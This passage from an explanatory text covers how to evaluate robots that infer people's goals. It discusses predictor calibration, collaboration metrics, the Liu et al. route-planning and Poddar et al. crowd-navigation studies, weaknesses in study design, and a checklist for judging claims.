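| Expected calibration error | 20 points | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Turns towards the wrong mug | 25 | 5 |
| Average remaining cost | 5.25 | 4.75 |

The first predictor makes the arm turn every time, which is worse than if the arm had ignored the predictions and always gone forward, where the penalty is 5. The two predictors are equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would show no difference between them.

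A designer could use recordings to correct the first predictor so that it outputs 75% instead of 95%. The arm would then never turn, and the penalty would fall to 5. That is an improvement, but even a perfectly calibrated predictor can be useless if, like this one, it cannot distinguish clear reaches from ambiguous ones.

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, applied this kind of correction to a system that predicts a person's next action in everyday activities. The correction cut miscalibration roughly tenfold without changing accuracy. The system helps only when its corrected confidence is high. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) describes a robot that uses a small set of recorded interactions to decide how often it must ask for help to stay within a risk level the user has chosen.

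Such corrections may not carry over to new people or places, as Gesnouin and colleagues found with pedestrians. Small samples are also unreliable. A perfectly calibrated robot that makes 20 independent predictions at 90% confidence still has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right.

### Measuring the collaboration

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | From the start signal until the task is done | Leaving out failed attempts makes a method look faster |
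| Human idle time | Share of the task the person spends waiting | Someone undoing the robot's mistake does not count as idle |
| User input | Time spent pushing the stick, or the total size of the pushes | People may push less because they have given up correcting the robot |
| Collisions | Contacts and near misses per attempt | With none in 20 attempts, the true rate could still be 14% |
| Perceived control and trust | Ratings after using each version | Novelty, and opinions people held beforehand |

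Before the workbench study by Huang and colleagues began, participants generally trusted robots with simple tasks but had significantly lower expectations of how well robots recognise intentions. Asking for ratings before and after a session helps separate such prior opinions from the effect of the robot.

People may rate a robot's contribution to the team more highly when it anticipates their actions, even if the work does not go significantly faster. In the cart factory, Hoffman and Breazeal found that anticipation did not significantly improve the average building time or change human idle time. Yet people rated the anticipating robot's contribution to the team's fluency at 5.7 out of 7, against 4.1 for a robot that only reacted. The delay between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool totalled about 10 seconds per cart with the anticipating robot and 15 with the reactive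 one. People may have noticed that delay more than the total time. But the researchers chose these measures of fluency after the experiment, so this explanation needs a separate test.

### A study in which goal inference helped

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) ran the online route-planning game that Dragan summarised, and reported it in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. A participant and a virtual robot had to complete five or six tasks at different places on a screen. Either could do some tasks alone, but others needed both at once. The participant clicked on a task, and their avatar travelled to it.

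Each participant played with three robots. A fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became unworkable. A reactive robot replanned each time the participant reached a task. A predictive robot replanned while the participant was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot inferred the destination with Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann model. For the other half, the game gave it the destination.

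The researchers recruited 234 people and analysed the results of 196, mostly because the others had failed attention checks. Each played 45 rounds.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Increase in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive instead of fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Inferring the goal instead of reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Told the goal instead of reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The inferring robot had the wrong goal 27% of the time, yet it saved about two-thirds as much time as the robot that was told the goal. It kept replanning, so its mistakes probably did not last long. It also went for the same task as the participant less often than the reactive robot did (8.6% vs. 14.6% of the time).

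Oddly, the robot that inferred the goal completed slightly more of the one-person tasks than the robot that knew it, perhaps because it went off to do other tasks when it guessed wrong. The amount of work a robot does is therefore a poor measure of how well it understands its partner.

The study is strong evidence that prediction helped in this game, but the game left out much of what makes people hard to predict. Participants chose only the destination, and their avatars followed a preset curve, so nobody could hesitate or turn back. The timer stopped while people were choosing, so a robot that made the choice harder would not have lost any time. The researchers also selected layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently. In 2026, Fang and colleagues tested a drone that finished shared tasks sooner when it inferred people's next task than when it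 went to the nearest task.

### A study in which better prediction did not help

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) had a robot cross a small laboratory space among people. In some trials, three people walked naturally. In others, one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, or suddenly turned back. The robot predicted their paths either with a neural network called S-GAN or by assuming constant velocity.

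When S-GAN produced 20 possible paths, its average error was lower than constant velocity's in all three situations. With three people, for example, it was 0.26 metres rather than 0.39. But there was no significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to cross.

S-GAN's lead in accuracy was probably smaller than it looks. Its score seems to count only the best of its 20 predicted paths, and when it produced a single path, it beat constant velocity only in the trials with three people. The researchers suggest that its errors, often close to a metre, were too large for a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. The robot also sometimes departed from the path S-GAN predicted for it, which probably made the forecasts of people's movements less valid.

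The study ran only 10 or 20 trials per method in each situation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. People also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN, but the researchers had not planned to measure this.

The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues compared knowing the goal early with learning it late, and their robot needed the goal to choose its own task. Poddar and colleagues compared two ways of predicting movement, and their robot only had to avoid people and could change direction ten times a second. They did not test a robot without prediction, so their result does not show that prediction is useless.

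### Common weaknesses

Many simulations generate people's behavior from the same human model that the robot uses to interpret it. In such a simulation, a robot that assumes a β of 1 would look perfectly calibrated, although it would be overconfident with the less predictable woman in the earlier example. A better simulation would also include people who plan only a short way ahead, act out of habit or misunderstand the controls.

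Studies with people are often small, and the participants are often young. Huang and colleagues had 10 participants with an average age of 30, and Fu and colleagues had 12 from a university campus with an average age of 22. Suppose a robot saves people 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds across people. If everyone tries both versions, a study of 12 people has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 34 people for an 80% chance. Even then, results from students may not predict how well an assistive arm would work for someone with a tremor.

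Short sessions can hide both benefits and problems. Hoffman and Breazeal's participants built only ten carts, which left the robot little time to recover from their early experiments with different orders. A "best score" on the screen probably encouraged them to keep experimenting. In a longer study, the robot might have learned more about each person, but people might have grown tired of its mistakes.

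Most tests also give the robot a list that includes the true goal, so they cannot show what happens when the person's goal is not on the list. The test is easier still when a researcher acts as the partner, because the researcher knows what the robot can recognise. In the physical cooking trials of critical decision points, the researcher playing the cook also described each action aloud, so the robot did not have to recognise actions from video.

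### Which baselines to include

Suppose the woman takes 20 seconds to fetch a mug alone, 16 with an arm that helps her towards the nearest mug, 15 with an arm that infers her goal, and 12 with an arm that is given her goal in advance. Goal inference saves 5 seconds compared with no assistance, but only 1 second compared with the nearest-mug rule. Perfect inference could save another 3 seconds. If she also took 16 seconds with the arm that is given her goal, better inference would not help, and the designer should improve how the arm moves.

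Fu and colleagues' results show why the comparison with no assistance matters. On the tasks the researchers had prepared all three assistants for, their system succeeded more often and took less time than the other two assistants. But people using the joystick alone succeeded about as often and took about as long as people using the system. The system's main measured advantage over the joystick alone was that people spent less time steering.

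A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that goal inference helps:

1. Did the researchers compare the system with no assistance, a simple heuristic and a robot told the true goal?
2. Did they test the predictions on people who were not in the training data?
3. Do they report log loss or calibration at the point when the robot has to act, as well as accuracy?
4. Did any simulated people behave differently from the robot's human model?
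5. Did anyone pursue a goal that was not on the robot's list, or change their mind?
6. Were the participants similar to the intended users, and were there enough of them to detect a useful benefit?
7. Did they use the robot for long enough to get used to it, without knowing how it worked?
8. Do the results include failed attempts, collisions and people's sense of control, and explain why any participants were excluded?
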